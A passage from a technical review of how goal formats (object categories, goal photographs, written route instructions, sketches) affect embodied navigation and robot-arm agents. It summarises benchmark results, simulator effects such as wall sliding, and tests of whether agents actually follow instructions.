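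To fix this, they trained a separate model to write the text. On a corrected version of the benchmark, this raised the success rate on new categories from 63.6% to 69.6%, compared with 91.6% when the text was always right. Having a single model write the text and choose the actions lowered the rate to 50.7%. The benchmark needed correcting because it had counted some valid stops as failures, for instance when the goal was a couch and the label was "sofa". The demonstrator, which had the true labels, scored 72% under the old rules and 96% under the new ones.

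General-purpose AI models now do better than most agents trained for this task. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the models worked only from camera images, without a map or position sensor, and could make only a few basic movements. On 100 episodes of a benchmark with six categories, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 91%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 88%, and a human tester in 89%. On a harder benchmark with 21 categories, the best model reached 69% and the tester 71%. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a system built on the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B, scored 81.1% on the first benchmark and 51.6% on the second, a wider gap.

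Zhou and colleagues also had a model review the 63 episodes that Opus 5.5 failed across three object-goal benchmarks. The target was visible at the end of 39 episodes, and only 16 were unfinished searches. Some of the 39 are probably scoring errors, because the scoring requires the agent to stop near one of a fixed set of viewpoints and does not count unlabelled objects.

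## A photograph as the goal

An object-goal agent can learn during training what bowls look like. An agent that receives a photograph gets a new picture in every episode, often of a place it has never been, so it has to learn how to compare pictures. Researchers disagree about how hard this is. *Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Image-Goal Navigation* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) ranks image goals as harder than point goals but easier than object goals, which require the agent to connect what it sees with human labels. *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2024) considers image goals much harder than object goals, because the agent has to learn the matching itself.

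In the usual version of the task, the photograph is taken from a random spot in the building with a camera like the agent's own. The agent succeeds if it stops within a metre of that spot. In most of the experiments below, the agent has a colour camera but no map, depth sensor or position reading.

The agent needs to work out the relative pose from the photograph, meaning the goal camera's position and orientation relative to its own. Suppose a refrigerator is 20 pixels wide in the agent's view and 40 pixels wide in the photograph. If the cameras are identical, the goal camera was about half as far from the refrigerator as the agent is, so an agent 4 metres away can infer that the goal is about 2 metres from the refrigerator. The refrigerator's place in each frame helps to narrow down the direction. A photograph therefore contains a coordinate goal that the agent has to work out. It can do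 this without recognizing refrigerators, provided it can match the parts of the two pictures that show the same thing. But if the agent is still in the bedroom and the photograph shows the kitchen, there is nothing to match, and the agent has to explore.

Robot arms given a photograph of the finished task make a similar comparison, and some agents accept words instead, as later sections describe.

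### Three ways to compare two pictures

The simplest design is separate encoding, also called late fusion. One network turns the agent's view into a list of numbers, another does the same with the photograph, and the policy receives both lists. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the photograph's list is the same whatever the agent sees, so the policy has to work out the difference between the two scenes from the compressed versions. The paper argues mathematically that this is harder to learn, but adds that the argument only compares two upper bounds and does not prove that separate encoding must be worse.

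Stacking combines the goal photograph and the agent's view before the network processes them. Each colour picture has three channels (red, green and blue), so stacking the two gives a single six-channel picture. Each of the network's first filters then covers the same small region of both pictures. If the refrigerator is on the left of one picture and on the right of the other, only deeper layers, which cover larger regions, can match its two appearances.

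Cross-attention can match distant regions directly. The version that Bono and colleagues used cuts each 112 × 112 pixel picture into 49 patches. For each patch i of the agent's view, it computes a weight for every patch j of the photograph:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors of length d that the network computes from the two patches. If the scaled product is 5 for the patch of the photograph that shows the refrigerator's handle and 0 for each of the other 48 patches, the handle's patch gets a weight of about 0.76, wherever it is in the photograph.

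In *FGPrompt*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared several designs after 50 million training steps each. The agent succeeded in 13.0% of episodes when it encoded the photograph and its own view separately, and using one set of weights for both raised this only to 14.6%. Placing the pictures side by side gave 54.8%, and stacking them gave 78.9%. The researchers also built a network in which features of the photograph adjust how the network processes the agent's view. The agent succeeded in 77.3% of episodes when these features kept their layout, but in only 32.0% when they were averaged over the whole picture. The agent apparently needs to know where in the photograph each detail is.

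The pattern also appears outside buildings and reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues found it in their picture puzzles, and *ViNT* (2023), which describes a navigation model for real robots, also reports that separate encoding performed poorly. But Sun and colleagues used a simulator with unusually forgiving walls, and this mattered a great deal.

### Sliding along walls

In Habitat, the simulator used in many of these experiments, an agent that walks into a wall slides along it by default. If sliding is turned off, the agent stops at the wall, as a real robot would, and usually has to turn before it can move on.

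Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained agents of each design under both settings. Each agent trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings, with the same reward and the same kind of memory. The researchers then tested it in 14 other buildings, under the same setting as in training.

| How the agent compares the pictures | Success with sliding | Success without sliding |
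|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding, small network | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Stacking, small network | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Stacking, small network with regrouped pixels | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Stacking, vision transformer | 71.1% | 35.3% |
| Cross-attention, no pretraining | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cross-attention, pretrained | 90.5% | 81.7% |

The third row is the design from Sun and colleagues, which moves neighbouring pixels into extra channels so that each filter covers a larger area. The fourth row is a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of a picture to one another.

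With sliding on, stacking looked nearly as good as a much larger pretrained network, which suggested that an agent could learn to compare pictures from reward alone. With sliding off, the success rates of the stacked agents fell by about half or more, while the pretrained agent lost only 8.8 points. (One summary line in the paper labels sliding on as the realistic setting, but the rest of the paper makes clear that it is sliding off.)

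The third agent in the table, trained without sliding, usually failed by stopping too early, more than a metre from the goal. An agent of the same design that trained with sliding and then had to navigate without it mostly failed by running out of time. It was usually stuck far from the goal, probably because it was still trying to slide.

### Practice in the easier world

Sliding might simply make the task easier, in which case the two versions of an agent would have much the same abilities. Monaci and colleagues tested this on the small stacked network with regrouped pixels by taking an agent trained with sliding, or parts of one, and running it without sliding.

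| Parts taken from the agent trained with sliding | Training without sliding | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole agent from scratch | 31.7% |
| All | None | 54.6% |
| All | Whole agent trained further | 65.7% |
| Image comparison only | This part trained further, the rest from scratch | 38.5% |
| Memory and action choice only | These parts trained further, image comparison from scratch | 6.1% |

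The second row is the most surprising. An agent trained only with walls it could slide along did far better with walls it couldn't slide along than an agent trained with those walls from the start. The first agent must have learned something with sliding that the other had not.

Some of this benefit came from the ability to compare pictures, since transferring that part alone gave 38.5%. That gain is modest, and the result is still below the 44.6% that the plain stacked network reached without transfer. Most of the benefit appeared only when the parts were transferred together. This makes sense because the memory and action choice had learned to interpret the output of one image network and were of little use with a new one.

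The pretrained agent shows the opposite pattern. It reached 59.5% when trained with sliding and tested without it. Further training without sliding raised this to 79.6%, still below the 81.7% of the version trained without sliding throughout. Practice with sliding therefore helped the agent that still had to learn to compare pictures, but not the pretrained agent, which already could.

One explanation, from Monaci and colleagues, is that an agent rarely reaches the place in the photograph if it keeps getting stuck, so it gets little practice at comparing the photograph with a view of the same scene or at covering the last few metres. Sliding carries it past the obstacles, so it sees the goal more often. Object-goal agents that learned by imitation similarly got too little practice at stopping.

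The researchers confirmed that the agents kept getting stuck, but the rest of the explanation is conjecture. A test could leave sliding disabled and start many training episodes close to the goal, much as the courier agent in the street-view experiments began with nearby destinations. If the problem is that agents see the goal too rarely, these agents should learn to compare pictures without sliding.

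### Reading the relative pose from the network

Monaci and colleagues also tested whether each agent's image-comparison network encodes the relative pose. They froze the network and trained a probe to predict the pose from its output. They scored the probe on pairs of pictures with enough overlap, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the true pose.

For the stacked network with regrouped pixels, the probe was correct in 18.4% of cases after training with sliding and in 12.5% after training without it. For separate encoding, it was correct in 7.6% to 9.0%. The probe scored 5.8% even on a network from an agent with a success rate of zero, so the low figures are not far above what a nearly useless network gives.

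The network design and the probe were the same in both cases, so the drop from 18.4% to 12.5% supports the idea that agents trained without sliding learn less about comparing pictures. The agent trained first with sliding and then without it kept this ability, at 18.2%.

Monaci and colleagues also report that pose accuracy correlates with navigation success across all the networks, but the correlation is loose. With a more lenient limit of 2 metres and 20 degrees, the probe was correct in 29.3% of cases for the plain stacked network and 29.6% for a network with separate encoding and regrouped pixels. With sliding on, the agent with the plain stacked network succeeded in 83.2% of episodes, and the other agent succeeded in 12.5%. An agent can evidently navigate well even when a probe recovers the pose poorly from its network. It may need only a rough direction that it can correct at every step,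 or it may use cues that the probe did not measure.

For the pretrained network, the probe was correct in 92.1% of cases. This is weak evidence about navigation training, because the network had already been trained on this exact task. A more informative test used only the outputs of the first half of the same network, which encodes the pictures separately before cross-attention combines them. The probe was then correct in 14.8% of cases. Good features for each picture were not enough for this probe without a stage that compared the pictures patch by patch.

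### The photograph and the simulator

Sliding also affects agents whose goal is a point rather than a photograph, and Kadian, Truong and colleagues discovered the problem with such agents in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They ran nine agents in a real room with obstacles and in a scanned copy of it. When the simulator allowed sliding, success in simulation hardly predicted success on the robot (a correlation of 0.18). Agents had learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles, and the simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line went through a wall. When the researchers switched sliding off for the simulated tests, the correlation rose to 0.84.

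Their results also show roughly how much an agent loses without sliding when its goal is a coordinate. Like Monaci and colleagues, they trained agents for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings. A point-goal agent with a colour camera had an SPL of 0.62 when trained and tested with sliding, and the best comparable agent without sliding had 0.43, a loss of 31%. With a depth camera the loss was 11%. The three stacked image-goal agents lost between 47% and 56% of their SPL, and the pretrained one lost 14%. The comparison is approximate because the robots differed in size and turning angle, and the point-goal agents trained without sliding also had noise in their movements.

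Part of the stacked agents' loss therefore probably comes from harder collisions, which would hurt an agent with any goal format. The rest plausibly comes from the photograph. A coordinate gives the agent a direction from the first step, so it can learn to use its goal even in episodes where it gets stuck, whereas a photograph gives no direction until part of the pictured scene comes into view. If the agent rarely gets that far, its goal input is useless for most of its training. The simulator setting determined how often this happened, and the photograph made it more harmful to learning.

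The pretrained agent's small loss shows that using a photograph as the goal doesn't have to cause a large one. But that agent had the advantage of training on millions of labelled pairs of pictures before it took its first step.

### Learning to compare before learning to navigate

Bono and colleagues pretrained the cross-attention network in two stages. In the first, called cross-view completion, the network received two overlapping views of a scene and had to fill in hidden parts of one of them. The other view often shows what is missing, so learning which patches correspond helps the network fill them in. This stage used 1.8 million image pairs and no information about camera positions.

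In the second stage, the network learned to predict the relative pose and the visibility v, which is the share of the photograph's patches that are visible in the agent's view. A close-up of a sink may be completely visible in a view of the whole kitchen, so v is 1. In the reverse case most of the kitchen is missing from the close-up, and v is low. With asterisks for the true values, the error for one pair was

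L = |v − v*| + 1[v* > 0.2] · (|t − t*| + |R − R*|)

where t is the position of the goal camera relative to the agent and R is its rotation. The term in square brackets is 1 if more than a fifth of the photograph is visible and 0 otherwise. The network therefore didn't have to guess a pose when the pictures hardly overlapped. Bono and colleagues expected visibility to be useful in its own right, since low visibility suggests exploring and high visibility suggests heading for the goal. This stage used nearly 69 million pairs from a simulator that supplied the correct answers.

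They then froze the network and trained the rest of the agent on reward for 100 million steps.

| Pretraining | Correct poses (within 1 m and 10°) | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.8% |
| Pose and visibility only | 39.7% | 23.6% |
| Cross-view completion only | – | 65.7% |
| Both | 92.5% | 81.2% |

Training on completion helped more than training on pose estimation, although it involved no poses. Without it, the network did not learn to estimate poses well. The agent seems to need to be able to find matching parts before it can estimate the pose well. When Bono and colleagues plotted the strongest attention weights, the weights linked patches that showed the same part of the scene, though nobody had labelled any matches.

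Pose pretraining did not help agents that encode the images separately. Such an agent succeeded in 10.1% of episodes without pretraining, and a version with pose pretraining and an extra image network succeeded in 8.0%. An agent with a small cross-attention module on top of an ordinary image network succeeded in 7.4% with or without pose pretraining, so cross-attention alone is not sufficient either.

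The pretrained agent appears to do more than turn the photograph into coordinates and then behave like a point-goal agent. When it received only the predicted pose and visibility instead of the network's full output, it reached just 20% success during training. The full output must contain other useful information, perhaps about how reliable a match is.

*Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) suggests that practice with poses may be unnecessary. Its agent used a frozen, general-purpose pretrained vision network, with cross-attention layers trained along with the rest of the policy. These layers came to match parts of the two pictures without being directly trained to do so. Because the vision network was pretrained, this result doesn't show that an agent can learn everything from reward.

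### A picture of one object from another camera

A photograph from a random spot may show only a bare wall, and few users would take one with the robot's camera at the robot's height. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined a variant that avoids both problems. An instance-image goal is a picture of one particular object, such as the user's own armchair, from a camera whose height, angle and field of view differ from the agent's. The agent has to reach that armchair, but it doesn't have to find the spot where the camera stood.

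This changes what the agent can match. At distance D, a camera with a horizontal field of view f captures a strip 2D · tan(f/2) wide. An armchair 1 metre wide and 2 metres away fills 43% of the picture's width if the field of view is 60 degrees, but only 14% if it is 120 degrees. With the 60-degree camera, the armchair would have to be 6 metres away to look that small. Krantz and colleagues chose the field of view at random between 60 and 120 degrees, so an agent could no longer infer distance by comparing sizes, as in the refrigerator example, unless it also worked out what kind of camera took the picture. But the new task doesn't require the exact pose, and the object always belongs to one of six familiar categories, such as beds and chairs, so an agent can get further by recognizing the object.

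A baseline agent with separate encoding learned the training set over 3.5 billion steps but succeeded in only 5.5% of episodes in new buildings, even though it also had a depth camera and position readings.

Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of a different camera by keeping the ordinary task but varying the goal camera's height, tilt and field of view. The stacked agent succeeded in 64.6% of episodes, while the agent that used features of the photograph to adjust how it processed its own view succeeded in 70.2%. The two had been about equal when the cameras matched. Stacking relies on corresponding regions lying near each other in the two frames, and a different camera moves them apart. After training on ordinary photographs, the same two designs succeeded in just 3.4% and 9.9% of episodes with instance-image goals. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar viewpoints and longer episodes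 caused the low success rates.

The pretraining by Bono and colleagues had a similar built-in assumption, because all its image pairs came from matching cameras. The unmodified network was useless for instance-image goals. The researchers added small trainable layers and trained them on reward, half of the time on the new task. The agent succeeded in 61.1% of episodes at its best checkpoint and 59.3% on average over the last five. The system in *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (2023), which matches picture details explicitly and needs no training on the task, had reached 56.1%.

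A more recent system, *AnyImageNav* (Deng, Yuan and Fang, 2026), does convert the photograph into a position. The robot explores the building by heading for areas that resemble the photograph. Once the resemblance is strong enough, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from sets of pictures estimates where the photograph was taken, and the robot goes there. The system succeeded in 93.1% of episodes with ordinary photographs and in 82.6% with instance-image goals, with average position errors of 0.27 and 0.21 metres. It also receives depth images and its own exact position, so these figures are not comparable with those of agents that have only a colour camera. With this extra information, it can place the estimated goal on its map and plan a route to it as it would for a coordinate.

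## Route instructions in words

A photograph shows an agent where to stop. A written route also describes the way there. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent receives an instruction such as "Turn left, walk up the stairs. Enter the bathroom." and has to carry it out in a building it has never seen. Because the instruction specifies a path as well as an end point, an agent can reach the end without following the words. (Descriptions of a target object, which a later section covers, leave the path to the agent.)

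Much of the research uses Room-to-Room (R2R), a benchmark from 2018. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints in photographed buildings and sees a panorama at each one. Every route comes with three human-written instructions, which average 29 words each. The agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the route.

Every R2R route is the shortest path between its start and end. An agent that takes the shortest path to the right place will therefore follow the described route even if it ignores most of the description.

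### Agents without a camera or without words

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, tested how well agents could navigate in R2R without the image, the instruction or both. They replaced the missing inputs with zeros during training and testing, and kept the network the same. All the agents still received their previous action and a list of available moves, so even the agent with neither input could detect a wall.

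| Inputs | Success when trained along the correct route | Success when trained on its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Image only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

These figures are for unfamiliar buildings. An agent that picked a random direction and walked up to five steps succeeded in 16.3% of episodes.

In the first column, the agent always followed the correct route during training, whatever it predicted. The agent without a camera did best, and the one with neither input slightly outperformed the simple rule. The agent with neither input could still exploit regularities in the routes, which seldom turn left immediately after turning right and tend to have a typical length. In the second column, the agent followed its own predictions during training and learned from corrections towards the goal. It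 then did much better with both inputs than with either alone. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helped it connect words with images.

The goal format and the routes were the same in both columns, so the training procedure determined whether having both inputs was an advantage. But this experiment only shows how well agents can do when they have never had one of the inputs. To find out whether a normally trained agent uses its instructions, researchers have to change the instructions after training.

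### Rewarding the arrival or the route

In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) trained two agents on the same instructions but with different rewards. They first needed routes where an agent could reach the goal without following the instructions, so they joined pairs of R2R routes, along with their instructions, where one route ended close to the start of the other. In the resulting benchmark, Room-for-Room (R4R), the test routes in unfamiliar buildings average 20.2 metres in length, but their start and end points average only 10.1 metres apart. In R2R, both averages are 9.5 metres.

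SPL would penalize an agent for following such an indirect route. Jain and colleagues therefore introduced coverage weighted by length score (CLS). Its first part measures how close the agent's path P comes to each point r of the described route R:

PC = (1/|R|) · Σ exp(−d(r, P) / d₀)

Here |R| is the number of points on the route, d(r, P) is the walking distance from r to the nearest point of P, and d₀ is the distance that counts as arrival. The second part compares the length of the agent's path, PL(P), with the length one would expect for that coverage, E = PC · PL(R):

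CLS = PC · E / (E + |E − PL(P)|)

Suppose an instruction leads around three sides of a square courtyard, each 6 metres long, and the agent takes the fourth side instead. The route has four points, one at each corner. The agent visits the first and last and misses the other two by 6 metres. With d₀ = 3 metres, PC is (1 + 0.14 + 0.14 + 1)/4, or about 0.57. The expected length is 0.57 × 18, or about 10.2 metres, but the agent walks only 6, so the second factor is 10.2/(10.2 + 4.2) = 0.71. Its CLS is 0.40 and its SPL is 1, whereas an agent that follows the instruction has a CLS of 1 and an SPL of 0.33.

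Both agents started by imitating the described routes. After that, the arrival agent received rewards for getting closer to the end point and for stopping near it. The fidelity agent received a reward only when it stopped. This reward was its CLS, plus 1 if it stopped near the end point. The agents also differed in when they received rewards, but rewarding the fidelity agent for improvements in CLS along the way made no noticeable difference.

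On the original R2R routes, the two agents had similar success rates, 41.1% and 40.8%. The table shows R4R results in unfamiliar buildings, with CLS on a scale of 0 to 100. An agent that moved at random had a success rate of 13.8% and a CLS of 22.3.

| Agent | Instruction in the test | Success | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Complete | 28.6% | 20.4 |
| Arrival | Last five words | 23.4% | 20.4 |
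| Arrival | None | 19.0% | 17.4 |
| Fidelity | Complete | 26.1% | 34.6 |
| Fidelity | Last five words | 18.9% | 25.3 |
| Fidelity | None | 15.5% | 23.0 |

The arrival agent followed the route equally badly whether it received the complete instruction or only the last five words. But it still used the instruction, since its success rate fell by almost ten points without one. The last five words, which usually describe where to stop, recovered about half of that loss. The fidelity agent's CLS fell by nine points when it received only the last five words, so it had been using the earlier words to stay on the route.

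Giving the agents an instruction for a different route had much the same effect as giving them none, so the losses are unlikely to be just a reaction to an empty input they had never seen in training.

The 14-point gap in CLS between the two agents is harder to interpret. The arrival agent walked 32.5 metres on average, far more than the length of the described route, and had a lower CLS than the random agent. Some of the gap therefore reflects wandering rather than neat shortcuts like the one across the courtyard. An agent with a different network, trained only by imitation, had a CLS of 29.6 without any reward for fidelity. The tests with shortened instructions are better evidence because they compare each agent with itself. They show that the reward can determine which part of a goal an agent uses, even when the goal's format and wording stay the same.

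### Nouns, directions and numbers

*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested which words in the instructions affected how nine agents navigated. Four agents followed instructions from R2R, and two followed English instructions from Room-across-Room (RxR), which has longer, less direct routes and instructions averaging 111 words. The other three followed directions through city streets in the Touchdown benchmark. All nine had trained on complete instructions.

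The researchers masked either the nouns, which made up 16% to 20% of the words, or six direction words such as "left" and "stop", which made up about 7%. To control for the loss of readable text, they also masked the same number of random words. The table shows how much each agent's success rate fell, as a percentage of its original value.

| Masked words | R2R (4 agents) | RxR (2 agents) | City streets (3 agents) |
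|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 20–38% | 32–48% | 6–36% |
| As many random words | 8–31% | 23–35% | 15–55% |
| Direction words | 11–23% | 28–39% | 45–90% |
| As many random words | 3–12% | 9–14% | 8–23% |

Every indoor agent lost more performance when nouns or directions were masked than in the corresponding control, so these agents used both. The outdoor agents depended mainly on directions. Masking nouns hurt them less than masking random words, probably because the random words included some directions. Their success rates were only 12% to 16% before masking. The 90% loss was a fall from about 15% to 1.5%, in an agent with a separate mechanism for deciding when to stop. Since "stop" was one of the masked words, the loss may have as much to do with stopping as with turning.

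The evidence that agents use the numbers in route instructions is weak. Replacing those numbers with wrong ones hurt two transformer-based agents slightly more than masking random words did. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents can count to some extent. The larger of the two losses was about 18 routes out of 1,000, a relative drop of 11% from a 16.3% success rate.

An agent can use a noun without grounding it in what it sees. To test grounding, the researchers blanked out the mentioned objects in the images instead of deleting the nouns from the text. This lowered the indoor agents' success by 5% to 24%, only 2 to 5 points more than blanking out the same number of random objects. If an agent matches the word "sink" to the sink in view, hiding the sink should lower its success about as much as deleting the word, but deleting nouns lowered success far more. The researchers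 therefore doubt that the agents match words to objects reliably. However, a kitchen with a blanked-out sink is still recognizable as a kitchen, so the agents may have grounded the words in the room as a whole.

### Two instructions at one fork

Agents have improved greatly since then. They now usually move in small steps instead of jumping between viewpoints, and many are built on large vision-language models. Zhou and colleagues, whose object-goal tests were discussed earlier, also gave general-purpose models 200 written routes, 100 each from R2R and RxR. On the R2R routes, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 83% of the time and a human tester 94%. On the RxR routes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 89% of the time and a human tester 83%. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 44 of the 200 routes. Another model reviewed these failures and judged that 15 involved a wrong route or target and 15 a wrong stopping place.

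These scores still measure whether the agent arrives. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a goal swap to test more directly whether modern agents follow the words. It took pairs of routes in R2R and RxR that share a stretch and then fork, and cut each instruction at the fork so that either ending could follow the same beginning. At each of 3,252 forks, the agent had the same view and history, and only the rest of the instruction differed. *NavBind* compared the agent's next four actions under the two instructions, for each of four vision-language-action models trained for navigation.

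| Model | Reported success on RxR | Same actions under both instructions | Both branches favoured by their own instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 73% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 71% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate and responded least to the instruction. It also chooses its actions partly at random, which makes identical sequences less likely, so changing the instruction may have had even less effect than 85.8% indicates.

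The last column shows how often, for both branches, the model gave the correct actions a higher probability under the matching instruction than under the other one. This check is needed because a model can respond to a changed instruction with different but wrong actions. Chance would give 25%, and Uni-NaVid was barely above that. In StreamVLN, the matching instruction made the correct actions 2.3 times as probable on average, as if the probability of "left" rose from 0.26 to 0.60. In Uni-NaVid, it raised their probability by 1.3%.

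A model can also change its actions often because it is unstable. Sun and colleagues tested for this by changing only how the agent had reached the fork, while keeping the rest of the instruction and the correct actions the same. FutureNav repeated its actions in 27.7% of cases, so it changed them about as often when the correct actions stayed the same as when they changed. StreamVLN repeated its actions in 51.4%.

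StreamVLN also seems to have memorized some of its training instructions. It predicted the correct actions better from original instructions than from recombined ones, and the advantage was about twice as large on training routes as on routes in new buildings. Awkward joins in the recombined text would affect both kinds of route, so they don't readily explain the difference.

The test covers only four actions, so an agent that reacts a little late would appear to ignore the instruction. It also excludes the general-purpose models that now lead on these benchmarks. But it confirms the older finding that the success rate is a poor measure of whether an agent follows the instruction.

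A policy can learn to ignore instructions that it doesn't need in training, as with the mug that never moved. To prevent this, *CAST* (2025) proposes adding alternative instructions with matching actions to the training data. Robot arms have the same problem, as a later section describes.

### Reworded, wrong and impossible instructions

Uni-NaVid does use its instructions. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) masked words in the RxR instructions given to three agents. At a masking level of 50%, success fell by 12 points for NaVid, 21 for Uni-NaVid and 28 for ETPNav, an agent that plans on a map of waypoints. At 100%, all three navigated almost at random.

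The researchers also had a language model rewrite the instructions in other styles without changing the route. Formal and professional versions lowered Uni-NaVid's success by 31 to 36 points, more than the 50% masking did. But at the forks, changing the meaning of the instructions usually left its next actions unchanged. Uni-NaVid is evidently sensitive to wording, but that doesn't mean it follows the instructions. A drop in success after masking may only show that the agent handles unfamiliar text poorly.

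Sometimes an agent fails because the instruction is unclear. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) scored how clearly instructions specified the stopping place, and the instructions in failed attempts scored 17.7 points lower than those in successful ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some failures come from missing information, which no agent could recover from the words alone.

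An instruction can also name an object that isn't in the building. *VLN-NF* (2026) creates such cases by replacing the named target with a plausible but absent object. Agents may settle for a similar object or search indefinitely, since standard benchmarks give them no way to report that the target is missing.

Taking an instruction's words literally can cause a robot to fail. *IMAC-AgriVLN* (2026) describes a farm robot that had completed a route. When the researchers changed "signboard" to "billboard" in the instruction, the model's reasoning kept placing the billboard some distance away, and the robot drove into a fence.

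## The same robot demonstrations labelled with words, photographs, sketches and paths

Many of the comparisons so far changed something else along with the goal, such as the training routes or the network. Robot arms that learn by imitation allow a closer comparison, because researchers can record demonstrations once and label each one in several goal formats. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues did this in *RT-Sketch* (2024) with about 80,000 demonstrations of kitchen and office tasks. One policy received its goal as a sentence, another as a photograph of the finished scene, and a third as a line sketch of it.

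### Turning the last frame into a goal

Each demonstration was a recording of a person steering the robot, with a short instruction such as "move the apple near the orange". The sentence policy was RT-1, an earlier system that learned from these instructions. For the photograph policy, the researchers replaced the instruction with the last camera frame of the recording. If the frames are o₁ to o_T and the actions a₁ to a_T, every step t becomes a training example:

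(oₜ, g = o_T) → aₜ

When a demonstration is labelled with its own final scene, the label is always correct, because the actions did lead to that scene, and nobody has to write it. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that it works because the goal given to an agent doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method that is now the most common form of relabelling, also uses it to learn from failures. If a robot was supposed to put a mug on a shelf but left it on the table, the recording still shows how to put a mug on the table.

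The drawback is that the last frame shows much more than the goal. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes another robot policy that takes photographs as goals, mentions lighting and the positions of irrelevant objects as examples. In training, every demonstration ended in exactly the scene pictured, so a policy is never wrong to match every detail. Such a goal is over-specified, while the sentence "move the apple near the orange" is under-specified because it leaves open which side of the orange the apple should end up on and how close.

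A sketch was meant to fall between the two. Drawing 80,000 sketches by hand was impractical, so Sundaresan and colleagues trained a network to turn photographs into line drawings. They started with a network trained on 1,000 internet pictures, each outlined by five people. Then they sketched the last frames of 500 demonstrations, leaving out the robot's arm, and trained the network further on these sketches. The training penalized only differences from the closest human drawing, because two people can correctly outline the same object in different ways. The finished network then sketched the last frame of every demonstration.

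### Six skills and two measures

The researchers tested the policies on six skills from the training: moving one object near another, standing an object upright, knocking one over, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, and picking an object out of a drawer. They set up 15 scenes for each skill and recorded a sentence, a goal photograph and a hand-drawn sketch for every scene.

They measured the pixel error, the distance in the camera image between where the object ended up and where it was in the goal photograph. They also showed videos of the runs to 62 people, with 8 to 12 rating each skill. On a scale from 1 to 7, the raters judged whether the robot had done what the sentence described and whether the objects were arranged as in the goal picture.

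| Test | Sentence | Photograph | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.89 | 3.49 |
| Pick from drawer | 5.69 | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| Open drawer | 4.51 | 4.98 | 3.34 |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.63 | 5.36 |
| Stand upright | 7.84 | 4.18 | 5.08 |
| Move near, with extra objects | – | 7.95 | 4.78 |
| Ambiguous requests | 8.03 | – | 4.45 |

The numbers are average pixel errors, so lower is better. On the six ordinary skills, the raters gave all three policies high marks with few exceptions, and many of the differences in the table are smaller than the variation between runs.

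Pixel error penalizes the sentence policy for missing a position that the sentence doesn't specify. If the orange has free space on all sides, putting the apple on its left satisfies "move the apple near the orange", but it counts as an error if the photograph shows the apple on the right. The results fit this explanation. The sentence policy's error was lowest for closing a drawer, where the words allow only one end state, and highest for knocking objects over and standing them up, where the words don't specify a place.

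### Too much detail in the photograph

The photograph policy often kept grasping and shifting objects after the scene already matched the goal reasonably well, which sometimes undid its progress or knocked things off the table. Based on the reported rates for the six ordinary skills, this extra handling occurred in about 20 of 90 runs for the photograph policy, 5 for the sketch policy and 1 for the sentence policy. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute it to the photograph policy trying to match the goal pixel by pixel, which its training had always rewarded. The researchers measured pixel error in the frame where the scene looked most like the goal, not at the end of the run, so it does not fully reflect the damage.

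The problem grew worse when they added five to nine objects to the table and repeated the 15 scenes for moving one object near another. The photograph policy now retried excessively in 67% of runs, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. The photograph policy's pixel error rose from 3.89 to 7.95, while the sketch policy's rose only from 3.49 to 4.78.

The goals came from the original scenes, so evidently neither the photograph nor the sketch showed the extra objects, and neither policy could make the table match its goal exactly. The photograph policy had trained only on pairs in which the scene and the goal contained the same objects. The sketch policy had trained on drawings that left things out, so a missing object was less unusual for it. Colour may also have misled the photograph policy, which in one run picked up a blue can when it was supposed to move a blue bag of chips. A black-and-white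 outline has no colour to cause this mistake, but it makes other mistakes more likely.

### Too little detail in the sentence

The researchers then chose 15 scenes in which words specified the goal poorly. Some instructions mentioned an orange when there were several. Others used an expression that was unusual in the training data, such as "left apple", or made an abstract request, such as "complete the rainbow". The sentence policy's pixel error was 8.03, compared with 4.45 for the sketch policy, whose ratings were more than twice as high. The sentence policy often picked up one of the objects mentioned and then made no further progress.

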